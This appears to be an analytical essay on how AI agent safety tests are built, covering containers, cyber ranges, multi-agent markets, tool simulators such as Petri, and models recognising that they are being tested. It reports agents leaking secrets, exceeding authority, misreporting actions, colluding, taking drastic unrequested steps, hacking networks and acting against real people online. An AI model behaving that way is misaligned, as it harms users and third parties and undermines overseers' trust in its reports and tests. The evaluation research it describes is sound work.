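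For chat, the error from replaying an older model's conversations seems modest so far. Unlike GPT-5.2's prefixes, GPT-5.4's own prefixes include users' reactions to GPT-5.4's earlier messages. The effect of such differences is included in the prefix error, which never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues also report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and people mostly used them in similar ways.

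A new behaviour could cause a much larger error. Suppose a new agent offers to "clean up" old files in 2% of conversations, half of users accept, and the agent deletes something important in a tenth of those cases. The real failure rate is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 100 per 100,000 conversations. If the old agent never made this offer, no recorded user accepted it, so the replay contains no deletions of this kind, however many conversations the developer samples. An attentive auditor might still notice the offers and realise that they could lead to deletions.

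New abilities create a similar gap by changing what people ask for. Suppose a failure occurs 10 times per 100,000 turns in familiar uses. The new model can also file tax returns, this accounts for 5% of its traffic, and the failure rate there is 1,000 per 100,000. The overall rate is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5 per 100,000,

about six times the forecast from old conversations. The developer could replay every prefix perfectly and still be wrong, because nobody had asked the old model to file a tax return. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method copes with sudden changes in what a model can do.

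When an agent uses tools, the environment has to react to it even within a single response, because the agent may make hundreds of calls before it replies to the user. Each call can change files, accounts or messages that later calls depend on. If the old agent called the refund tool once, the recording contains only the payment service's reply to that call. If the new agent calls the tool a second time, the environment needs another way to determine whether another $80 leaves the account.

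## Environments built from running software and interacting agents

An environment that runs the payment software itself doesn't need a recorded or invented reply, because the second refund call reaches the same ledger as the first. A component-built environment treats files, mailboxes, websites and user accounts the same way. Designers have to list the parts of the system, but not the ways those parts might combine to cause a failure.

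### How an unplanned failure arises

Imagine that an office agent receives the request "Send our distributor the March discount list". The list shows the discount that each customer gets, and the distributor has no access to the folder that contains it. The agent puts a copy in a folder called Public, sends the distributor a link and deletes the copy 15 minutes later. The environment also contains a program that publishes everything in Public on the company's website at the start of every hour. If the program runs during those 15 minutes, events unfold as follows:

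| Event | What makes it possible |
|---|---|
| The distributor cannot open the original file | Permissions |
| A copy stays in Public for 15 minutes | Stored state |
| The hourly program runs during that time | Timing |
| The discount list appears on the website | A side effect of copying the file |
| A customer's purchasing agent reads it and demands the largest discount | Another agent's response |

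Every program followed its own rule, and nothing the agent did looks reckless in the transcript. The designer included the hourly program because the real company has one, without thinking about discounts. An emulated file server would probably have replied that the copy succeeded, and the episode would have ended there. Ten components can interact in 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, more than most teams would write tests for.

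Timing also affects whether a test reveals the leak. If requests arrive at random moments, the hourly program picks up the copy in 15/60, or 25%, of runs, so the chance that the leak occurs in none of ten runs is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. But many test environments start every run from the same saved state. If the simulated clock always starts at 9:05, the agent always deletes the copy well before 10:00, and the leak never happens, however many times the developer runs the test.

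Someone also has to notice the leak. A script that checks only whether the distributor received the list would pass every run. To catch a failure nobody anticipated, the tester has to compare the whole environment before and after the run, or have someone read the transcript for anything that looks wrong.

### Containers with real tools

A container runs software in isolation from the computer that hosts it, so an agent can delete real files or publish a real document without affecting anyone outside. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) uses containers to give agents a working command line, file system, Python interpreter and web browser, along with private copies of three web services that companies use to share files, store code and track tasks.

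The researchers wrote 80 tasks by hand, used GPT-4o to vary the social setting, and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. In some tasks the request is harmless but the easiest way to fulfil it is unsafe. In others the user is malicious, or a colleague or customer tries to manipulate the agent. Language models play the colleagues and customers, so these characters are still behavioural emulations, and they occasionally depart from their assigned strategy.

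Two graders examine each run. A script checks the final state of the environment for specific damage, such as a deleted file or a leaked document. GPT-4.1 reads the transcript and also counts unsafe actions that the agent attempted but didn't complete. The published unsafe rates leave out runs in which the agent got stuck before it reached the risky part of the task. The last column below includes those runs by multiplying the unsafe rate from GPT-4.1's grading by the share of runs that reached the risky part.

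| Model | Got stuck early | Unsafe among the rest (language model) | Unsafe among the rest (script) | Unsafe among all runs (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 49% | 49% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 35% | 53% | 52% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 66% | 33% | 36% |
| o3-mini | 43% | 73% | 32% | 41% |

The unsafe rate among runs that reached the risky part probably predicts the next model's behaviour better than the rate among all runs. Suppose a successor to Claude Sonnet 4 got stuck in only 5% of runs and was unsafe at the same rate as Sonnet 4 in the rest. Its overall unsafe rate would be 47%, up from 30%, purely because it was better at using a browser.

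Many of the failures came from models trying to be helpful. GPT-4o wrote a secret access key into a company's code to complete a request. Several models made a private code repository public when a fired employee asked them to, and some approved large discounts for a persuasive customer without the authority to do so. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was unsafe in 86% of tasks with a harmless request but only 30% of those with a malicious user, so a test made up of malicious requests would have greatly understated how often it was unsafe.

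The designers anticipated most of these risks, since each task comes with a script that checks for particular damage. However, Vijayvargiya and colleagues say the scripts often needed several revisions, because agents attempted unsafe actions in more ways than the first versions covered. The environment therefore produced these failures in ways the designers had not planned for, which a fixed list of replies could hardly have done.

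GPT-4.1, the language model that graded the transcripts, may have been the weakest component. Two experts reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs and considered 72% of them unsafe, while GPT-4.1 flagged only 36%. GPT-4.1 made two kinds of mistakes that more realistic software would not have corrected. It treated error messages as failed tasks, and it often missed cases where the agent carried out an unsafe request without saying it agreed.

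Checking the state of the system avoids some of these errors. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) gave six models dangerous instructions on a real operating system and inspected the system after each conversation. In 2.9% to 4.8% of cases, depending on the model, the agent refused in words although the dangerous operation had already taken place. In another 4.6% to 6.0%, it said it had complied when nothing had changed. Human reviewers found that the automatic judge of the system's state was wrong in about 2% of cases, so labelling errors could account for a fair part of the 2.9% to 4.8%.

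### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to test models on isolated hacking puzzles, but these were too simple and unrealistic, and they represented defensive monitoring poorly, as Ghanem explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). AISI has since built ranges, which it describes as networks of computers, services and vulnerabilities that experts have arranged into a chain of attack steps.

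One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Testers can easily score a planted chain by counting the completed steps, but this kind of test mainly measures whether a model can find what the designers hid.

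AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. Its designers modelled the likely threats and put the network through a security review, as a careful company would. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

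This is the best available example of a component-built environment producing a result nobody had written into it. The designers assembled a network they considered hard to enter, and the models found attack paths that AISI had not deliberately placed there. If a script or a language model had imitated the network instead, any weakness found would have been one that the script's author supplied or the language model made up.

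However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the models a head start. The runs don't show how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. The gap between these models and GPT-5.6 Sol is more trustworthy, provided that Sol's runs contained the same error. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence, but only for this network, and another company's might be much harder or easier to enter.

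It was also a test of ability, in which the models were supposed to attack and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. The result does not measure how often an agent would break into a network unasked. Measuring that would require a range in which the agent has an ordinary job and an attack happens to be a convenient shortcut.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result in an earlier comparison on The Last Ones, which has a planted chain, but it did not succeed on Zero Energy, a network without one. Zero Energy's stronger security may explain this just as well as the missing chain does.

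A range mostly leaves people out instead of emulating them. Nobody was watching the network in Zero Energy, and in AISI's earlier ranges a model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. Suppose each of the 32 steps in an attack had an independent 5% chance of alerting a security team that then stopped it. Only 0.95³², or 19%, of otherwise successful attacks would get through. But the quickest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, so an attacker could afford to try many networks.

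Results on a range may also transfer poorly to defence. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily find and fix real vulnerabilities.

### Markets and teams of agents

In a market, one AI agent's behaviour can depend on how another responds. Suppose two shops let agents set the price of the same $20 item. The first always charges 2% less than its rival. The second has better reviews and always charges 25% more than the first. If they take turns, each round multiplies the price by 0.98 × 1.25, or 1.225, and after ten rounds the first shop charges $152. A test with recorded prices would show nothing wrong with either agent. If the rival's recorded price stays at $20, the first agent keeps charging $19.60.

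A language model that plays a customer in such a test imitates a person, but if a shop's competitors will actually be AI agents, the tester can run the same kind of agent rather than an imitation. The tester still needs a formula or a simulated shopper to represent the buyers, and a formula in which everyone keeps buying at $152 would exaggerate the harm.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine multi-agent benchmarks. In one of them, *SafeAgents*, attacks on one set of tasks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a centrally coordinated team. This is fairly direct evidence that testing agents one at a time can underestimate the risk of using them together.

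Harm can also arise without an attacker. MAGPIE requires agents that hold private information to collaborate. Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed up to 50.7% of the sensitive information despite explicit instructions not to, and manipulated other agents in 38.2% of cases. In AgentLeak, checking only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of privacy violations, because agents also leaked information to one another.

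ColludeBench comes closest to a working market, with tasks that include two competing sellers and an auction. When agents colluded, consumer surplus (the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid) fell from 79.3 to zero. The benchmark's detection tests caught every case of collusion without a false alarm. But researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they already know which runs were collusive, so this seems to test whether monitors recognise a known kind of collusion. It doesn't establish how often agents would start colluding on their own.

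All nine benchmarks give agents a limited set of tools in a simplified setting, and none uses containers or live systems. Li and colleagues also found no benchmark that tests how one agent's error spreads through a real deployment of several agents. Errors that spread this way are the failures that multi-agent environments seem best suited to revealing, so the strongest argument for building such environments remains largely untested.

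### Fidelity and reported failure rates

The survey covers 40 benchmarks of agent safety published between April 2023 and March 2026. Only five use containers or live systems, 34 use structured tools in a sandbox, and in one, ToolEmu, a language model writes the tool results. The count of five may be too high, because the survey lists AgentDojo as containerised in one table and as a simulation of tool use in another. Zhang and colleagues also classify it as simulated.

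Li and colleagues conclude that unsafe behaviour is consistently more common in benchmarks with higher fidelity. Their main example compares OpenAgentSafety, which found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of tasks with harmless requests, with ToolEmu, which found a failure rate of 23.9%. If fidelity caused this difference, most published tests would make agents look much safer than they are.

The comparison is unfair, though, because the 23.9% is for the safest agent in ToolEmu, while the range of 50% to 86% covers all the models in OpenAgentSafety and excludes runs where they got stuck. The safest model in OpenAgentSafety, Claude Sonnet 4, was unsafe in about 30% of all runs across every type of task, which is not far above 23.9%. ToolEmu, which dates from 2023, also tested different models on different tasks, written by different designers.

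Differences in grading alone could produce a gap as large as the one the survey attributes to fidelity. The two graders in OpenAgentSafety reported unsafe rates of 73% and 32% for the same o3-mini runs.

Greater fidelity also may not always raise the rate. Real software gives an agent more ways to cause damage, but also more ways to get stuck. Between 35% and 49% of runs in OpenAgentSafety ended before the agent met any risk, often because it couldn't log in or navigate a website. With a simplified tool that always worked, more of those runs would have reached a point where the agent could do harm.

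The survey also tested whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks and measured the agreement with Kendall's W. For m benchmarks and n models, add up each model's ranks and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then, apart from a correction for ties,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94), so there was no evidence of agreement between the rankings.

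This is unsurprising, because the benchmarks measure different things. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, and ODCV-Bench tests whether they break rules to meet a target. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether agents obey instructions that an attacker has planted in their data. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may still follow planted instructions. InjecAgent's scores barely distinguish the models, since ten of the 11 scored zero.

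The AgentDojo scores also look odd. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently obeyed the planted instructions every time, while Grok 4.20, the least safe of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks, obeyed them least often. Li and colleagues calculated these scores by subtracting AgentDojo's "security" score from 1. If the "security" score is the rate of successful attacks, the ranking is reversed.

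The survey argues that the AgentDojo scores are genuine because most of the benchmark's separate settings rank the models similarly, but the settings would agree just as closely if the scores were inverted. Recalculating W with the correction for ties gives about 0.19 from the published scores and 0.56 with AgentDojo reversed. Someone should check whether the scores are inverted before relying on the survey as evidence that safety rankings are unrelated.

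Fidelity may still matter, but comparing separate benchmarks, however many, cannot isolate its effect. Isolating it would require running the same agents on the same tasks with the same grader, while replacing one piece of real software at a time with an imitation.

### Costs, missing parts and accidents

Building environments from real software is slow. According to the survey, a test takes about 8 hours with a real sandbox and 15 minutes with tools that a language model emulates. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that adding tasks is hard partly because more websites and other software are difficult to build. Their 356 tasks are variations on 80 originals, so they cover a narrower range than 356 unrelated tasks would.

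Coverage depends on what the designers include. If they had left the hourly publishing program out of the example above, the discount list would never have leaked in testing, and no one could have told from the results that anything was missing. Singh and colleagues propose that a claim about real use should be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. Under that rule, Zero Energy supports conclusions only about networks that nobody is defending, however realistic its software is. Errors that cancel each other out, like those in tuned climate models, can also hide a missing part.

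Setup errors can create failures that would not occur in real use. Suppose a tester forgets to renew the password for a simulated database, and the agent uses an administrator's password it finds in a file. The grader records a serious breach, which an agent with a working password might never have committed. The result is still worth keeping, because passwords also expire in real companies. But the frequency of the breach in the test reflects a mistake in the setup, so it can't predict how often the breach would happen in real use.

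Damage from one run can also affect the next. If an agent switches off a service in one test, a later agent may appear to have done it, or its task may have become impossible. Zhang and colleagues therefore restore the operating system around every test. In the cases people checked, the restore commands failed 2.85% of the time. Emulated tools have less of this problem because there is usually little to restore.

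Finally, an agent with real tools can do real harm if its environment is connected to anything outside. In July 2026, agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Cutting the connection prevents this, but it also removes every outside service the agent would normally use, so the tester has to supply a private copy or an imitation of each one.

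## Language models that write tool results, and the real parts added to them

The easiest way to imitate a service is to have a language model write its replies. The model, called a tool simulator, reads a description of the tools, the conversation so far and the agent's latest call, then writes a plausible result. Because it doesn't execute the call, a developer can test an agent on a bank's systems or a city's traffic lights without copying either. However, the simulator stores no data, so it has to work out an account's balance by rereading the transcript.

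### From ToolEmu to Petri

ToolEmu applied this approach to safety testing in 2023. Its 144 test cases cover 36 sets of tools, including ones for bank accounts, health records and door locks. In each case, the user makes a harmless request but leaves out something important (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025, *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*). For example, an agent asked to let Alice Smith in for a delivery may give access to the wrong person. A language model also grades the agent's safety and helpfulness.

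Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were valid real-world failures. Li and colleagues give the other 31.2% as ToolEmu's false-positive rate. Neither figure covers the failures that ToolEmu missed, which matter more to a developer deciding whether to release an agent.

ToolEmu also has an adversarial mode, in which the simulator reads the test case's list of risks and creates a situation likely to trigger them. If the list mentions confusing two people, the simulator can put two Alice Smiths in the address book. This exposes a suspected weakness quickly, but it doesn't measure how often the weakness would matter in real use, and it directs the search towards risks that someone has already listed.

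In 2025, Bonagiri and colleagues used this mode to test the effect of telling 12 models to quit a task when they could not rule out harm. Average safety rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72% of the tasks. Quitting that often may be sensible when the simulator is meant to create a danger in each task, but helpfulness would probably fall more in ordinary work.

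Developers now often use an auditing model that simulates the whole environment. The best-known example is *Petri*, which Anthropic released in October 2025 after trying it on 14 models. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to create. The auditor then writes the tested model's standing instructions, its tool definitions, the user's messages and the result of every tool call. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript, usually from 1 to 10, for various kinds of misbehaviour.

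Petri can create situations that ToolEmu's fixed cases do not cover. But its auditor both tests the model and writes the contents of the files and databases, and these two jobs can conflict. If its seed instruction is to find out whether the model will deceive a user, a tool result that makes deception more likely helps the auditor do that, even if no real system would have returned it.

### Why simulation errors accumulate

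A working database such as τ-bench's computes each result o from its stored state and the agent's call a. A basic tool simulator has only the transcript h:

(h, a) → o.

Suppose a shop's account holds $500 and the agent refunds $80. Forty calls later, the agent checks the balance. A real payment service reads $420 from its records. A language model simulating the service has to find the refund in the transcript and subtract it. If it misses the refund and writes "$500", the agent may reasonably conclude that the refund failed and issue it again. The grader then records a double refund that the simulator caused. The wrong balance also stays in the transcript, so later replies may be based on it.

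The simulator can make similar mistakes with files, such as inventing a plausible list of files for a folder and then returning a search result from a file that was not on the list. As with repeated attacks, the risk grows with the number of calls. If each reply had an independent 2% chance of contradicting an earlier one, nearly all runs with 200 calls would contain a contradiction. One wrong reply also makes others more likely.

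*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested an easier version of the task. It gave seven models the complete current state, the agent's call and the tool's code, so the models did not have to reconstruct anything from a transcript. It then compared 400 predictions per model with the results of running the code.

The models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% for calls that changed one thing, but no model exceeded 4% for calls that changed five. The models often missed side effects, such as an update to a second record, and many of their worst predictions were that nothing would change.

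The reply to the agent was often correct even when the predicted state was wrong. For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong state predictions for calls that changed three or more things came with a correct reply. An agent would see "Refund processed" and continue, while the simulated records no longer matched what it had done. Neither the agent nor someone reading the transcript would see any sign of the error until a later call depended on those records.

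These figures probably understate how useful the models would be in practice. The models ran without extended reasoning, and a prediction counted as wrong if any detail differed, including the exact time on a clock the model had no access to. However, the models had the tool's code, which simulators of outside services usually lack, and a developer who has the code can run it instead of simulating it.

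Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had language models predict whether an agent's action would lead to a safety violation. The models' predictions were much less reliable several steps ahead than for the next step.

### Small tools and second attempts

A small mechanistic part can fix some of these errors. For example, a language model can write 64 characters that look like a file's hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, but it has practically no chance of writing the right ones. Two commands that hash the same file may therefore return different values. A few lines of code can compute the real hash instead.

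AISI made this kind of repair when it tested whether GPT-6 Astra would tamper with outside software during a simulated hacking exercise. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, used an internal version of Petri in which language models simulated every tool call. They gave the auditor simple tools for values it had got wrong, including hashes, and warned it about its common mistakes. They also told it to watch for the tested model remarking on an inaccuracy and, when that happened, to replace the faulty result. A limit of 200 turns left room for these replacements.

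Most runs started from a compaction message, the summary that a long-running agent keeps when its transcript becomes too long. This let the researchers begin late in a task without simulating many hours of earlier calls. Skipping those calls also left fewer chances for contradictions.

Second attempts remove only the errors that someone notices. If the tested model recognises a false result but does not mention it, the auditor may leave the result in place. If the model wrongly calls a correct result false, the auditor may replace it. The repaired transcript looks more consistent but may still contain errors that affected what the model did.

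Simulation errors can also prevent a failure. In AISI's test, runs often ended because the model could not solve a simulated CAPTCHA or obtain a disposable email address, which it needed to create a false identity. One CAPTCHA's code had a bug, which the model identified. A real website might also have stopped the model, but a tester cannot assume that a simulated one is equally difficult.

### OpenAI's additions to its tool simulator

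Williams and colleagues faced a larger version of this problem when they replayed the tasks of coding agents. OpenAI could not recreate all the files, servers and accounts as they had been, and letting an unreleased model act on the live ones could have caused the harm that the test was meant to predict. The team therefore kept a language model as the simulator but gave it four sources of information:

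| Addition | What the simulator does with it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The original trajectory | Repeats a recorded result when the new agent makes the same call | The new agent may take a different path |
| The codebase from that time, in a container | Runs commands and returns what happens | Some commands need a network or other outside systems |
| A database of past calls and results | Copies the form of a tool's usual replies | The details come from other conversations |
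| Read-only access to network services | Looks up what a service contains | It cannot make a change and observe the effect |

Adding these parts produces a hybrid of emulation and mechanistic modelling, like some climate models. Only the container is fully mechanistic, because when a command changes a file there, the change persists for later commands. The first and third additions are recordings, but they help reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. These faults matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.

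The team used about 120,000 recorded runs by OpenAI employees. It chose only runs for which it had a complete copy of the code, so the results may not apply to work on systems that nobody could copy.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a conversation and two continuations, one real and one simulated, in random order. The judge had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of comparisons when the simulator had none of the additions, and in 49.5% when it had all four. A judge that guessed would be wrong 50% of the time. Every addition the team tested helped on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

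The comparison was demanding in one respect, because the judge could have used differences between the agents, as well as faults in the tool results, to tell real continuations from simulated ones. GPT-5.4 had produced the real continuations and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones. But the team had also refined the simulator's instructions over eight rounds, alternately making the simulator more convincing and the judge stricter, so the simulator may have become good at satisfying this judge in particular.

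The remaining gap is in the actions that can do the most damage. When an agent tries to delete a virtual machine or send a message, read-only access can confirm that the machine or recipient exists, but the simulator still has to make up the result. A made-up result is enough to catch an agent that deletes the wrong machine, because the call itself is the failure. It is much less useful if the harm depends on how the deletion affects other systems.

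### What a realism score proves

A score of 49.5% is an average, and the failures developers want to predict are rare. A simulator that was perfect in 99% of runs and obviously false in the other 1% would also score 49.5% (0.99 × 50%). If a serious failure happens once in 10,000 runs, all of those failures could fall within that 1%.

A judge may also mistake an unusual situation for a fake one. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real conversations and pick the more realistic one. It tended not to pick conversations with harmful requests, although they were equally real. Failures often begin in unusual situations, so a developer who adjusts a simulator until such a judge rates it realistic could remove some of the conditions that cause them.

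Changes that make an environment more realistic have had very different effects on measured misbehaviour:

| Change | Realism | Measured misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues gave Petri real instructions, tool definitions and code | Judge fooled in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6% | No significant change in cheating |
| Slater and colleagues gave Petri a real codebase, with Grok 4.5 as auditor | Up by 1.2 and 1.5 points on a 10-point scale | Cheating scores fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 |
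| Ahlqvist and colleagues refined each of the auditor's actions, testing Sonnet 4.6 | Judge fooled in 26% of comparisons, up from 10% | Rose |
| The same change, testing GPT-5.5 | Judge fooled in 6% of comparisons, up from 1% | Fell |

The first two rows concern similar tests, in which the tested model faces a coding task it cannot complete honestly. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Audit tools of the trade* that a fixed codebase may limit the auditor's freedom to create a tempting situation. The lower score could mean that the original test was contrived, or that the new one no longer gave the model much reason to cheat. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, scores were already near the minimum, so the codebase could not lower them much. None of these experiments includes the rate of cheating in real use, so they can't show which version was more accurate.

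In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked into why their results differed between models. Before each action by the auditor, a second copy of the tested model criticised several drafts of that action and chose the most realistic. The audits became longer and developed more gradually. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often because the requests now appeared within routine work.

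GPT-5.5's bad score in the original audits came mostly from drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly told to stand down and could not reach anyone. The realistic audits never combined these three conditions, so its score fell (lower is better). The lower score may be a better guide to everyday use if the combination is rare in real companies, but it is a worse guide to what GPT-5.5 would do if the combination occurred.

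Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a similar effect after its developers made planted opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious by placing them later and surrounding them with ordinary material. Some models then took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably because they missed or ignored the opportunities. The edits changed both the realism of the tests and the models' exposure to these opportunities, so the lower score does not show that the models were safer.

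Realism can also stay the same while misbehaviour varies widely. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took recorded coding sessions and had an auditor write the next few user messages and tool results. In a sample of 90 audits, a judge preferred the continued session to another real session in 42% of comparisons, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits written from scratch. But the judge also read the recorded part of each session, which must have made the continuations look more realistic.

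Realism scores alone could not have predicted how often each model misbehaved in the three situations that Lim and Neo tested. Average realism differed by less than two percentage points across the situations, but the rate of the misbehaviour being tested ranged from 1% to 94%, depending on the situation and the model. A model that hardly ever used a colleague's password might still start changing code when the user had only asked a question.

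The evidence on adding working software is also inconclusive. *ANCHOR* (2026) gave an auditor three new tools, one of which built working databases, file servers and messaging systems for each scenario. A score for how far the agent exceeded its instructions rose from 29.6 to 55.2. But the auditor received all three tools together, so the working software may not have caused the increase. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the tested model inside a real coding product, with that product's own instructions and tools. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that this raised the share of comparisons in which the judge was fooled from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8.

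As with simulated customers, comparing failure rates is a more direct test than comparing appearances. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own recorded coding tasks with simulated tools and found rates of misbehaviour similar to those in real use. This is better evidence for their simulator than the 49.5% figure, but it is also the easiest case. A model that repeats its own task will often make the same calls, so the simulator can return the recorded results. A new model that works differently would depend more on invented results.

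### A crossed design for locating the error

When an environment gives the wrong failure rate, a developer can find out whether the users or the tools are causing the error by running the same tasks with every combination of the two. The following example uses invented numbers.

A company has 1,000 recorded conversations in which customers asked for refunds. Each task has one version with the customer's real messages and another with messages that a language model writes from a summary of the same request. The agent's calls go either to a tool simulator or to an isolated copy of the company's payment software, with the accounts as they were at the time of the conversation. The agent and the grader stay the same. As in deployment simulation, each run ends when the agent next replies to the customer.

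| Share of tasks that fail (invented) | Simulated tools | Real tools |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 2% | 3% |
| Recorded users | 4% | 9% |

The bottom right-hand cell is closest to real use. Starting from the fully simulated environment, real tools add 1 point and recorded users add 2. If these effects were independent, using both would give 2 + 1 + 2 = 5%. The actual figure is 9%, so the interaction is

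9 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 4 points.

One explanation might be that real customers give incomplete order numbers, so the agent repeats calls, and only the real payment software makes a second payment when a call is repeated. Simulated customers give the right number at once, so the agent rarely repeats a call. The tool simulator replies "already refunded" to a repeated call because that is what a sensible service would do. A developer who replaced only the simulated tools with real ones would see the rate rise from 2% to 3% and might decide that the payment software wasn't worth the expense.

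Whether two effects interact can depend on whether the developer compares failure rates by subtraction or by ratios. Real tools multiply the failure rate by 1.5 with simulated users, and recorded users double it with simulated tools. If those ratios held in combination, the rate with real tools and recorded users would be 2% × 1.5 × 2 = 6%. The 9% in that cell is higher, so the effects interact by ratios too. At 6%, there would have been a 1-point interaction by subtraction and none by ratios.

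An interaction combines the uncertainty of all four cells, so the number of tasks matters. If the runs are independent and each cell has 1,000 tasks, the interaction's standard error is about 1.3 points and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. With 100 tasks per cell, the standard error is about 4 points, as large as the interaction.

The developer should also check which tasks failed. Suppose that, with recorded users, 40 tasks fail with simulated tools and 90 with real ones, but only 15 tasks are on both lists. The simulator found 15 of the 90 real failures and reported 25 others that did not occur with the real tools. The overall rate of 4% does not show how large either error is, because the two partly cancel. Agents vary between runs, so the developer would need to repeat each combination to learn how much of the mismatch is due to chance.

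Two of the studies above each cover part of such a table. Zhou and colleagues compared simulated customers with people, using τ-bench's working database for both. Williams and colleagues kept the recorded users the same and compared simulated tools with real ones. Neither study varied both parts, so neither could detect a failure that appears only when real customers and real software are combined.

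## What happens when the model recognises the simulation

Even an environment that combines real customers' messages with real software can give the wrong failure rate if the model notices it is being tested. The model may behave better than it would in real use if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, or worse if it thinks the people and accounts around it don't exist, because its actions then seem to have no real consequences.

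### Two kinds of awareness

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from simulation awareness. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can make the test underestimate misbehaviour. Simulation awareness is a model's belief that the people, services or tool results it encounters are not real, which can make the test overestimate misbehaviour.

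In the refund example, an agent that suspects it is in a safety test may check carefully for an earlier payment before it retries. An agent that thinks the payment service is fake may retry without checking, since nobody can lose $80. An agent can also hold one belief without the other. In a hacking exercise, it may know the network is artificial but not suspect that anyone is watching whether it stays within the rules.

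If a is the share of runs in which the model is aware, then

observed rate = (1 − a) × rate when unaware + a × rate when aware.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it is unaware of being tested or simulated. If evaluation awareness affects 80% of runs and lowers the rate in those runs to 2%, the measured rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If simulation awareness instead affects half of the runs and raises the rate in those runs to 30%, the measured rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20%. The measured rate could therefore be slightly more than a third of the true rate, or double it, depending on which kind of awareness the model has.

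The two effects can also cancel, like the errors in a tuned climate model, so a test that gives the right rate for one AI model may give the wrong rate for the next.

### How easily GPT-5.2 recognised tests

Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness in three ways. For the first column below, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from real use or an evaluation. For the second, a monitor searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). For the third, a monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

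| Source of the transcript | Recognised as an evaluation when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests of cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
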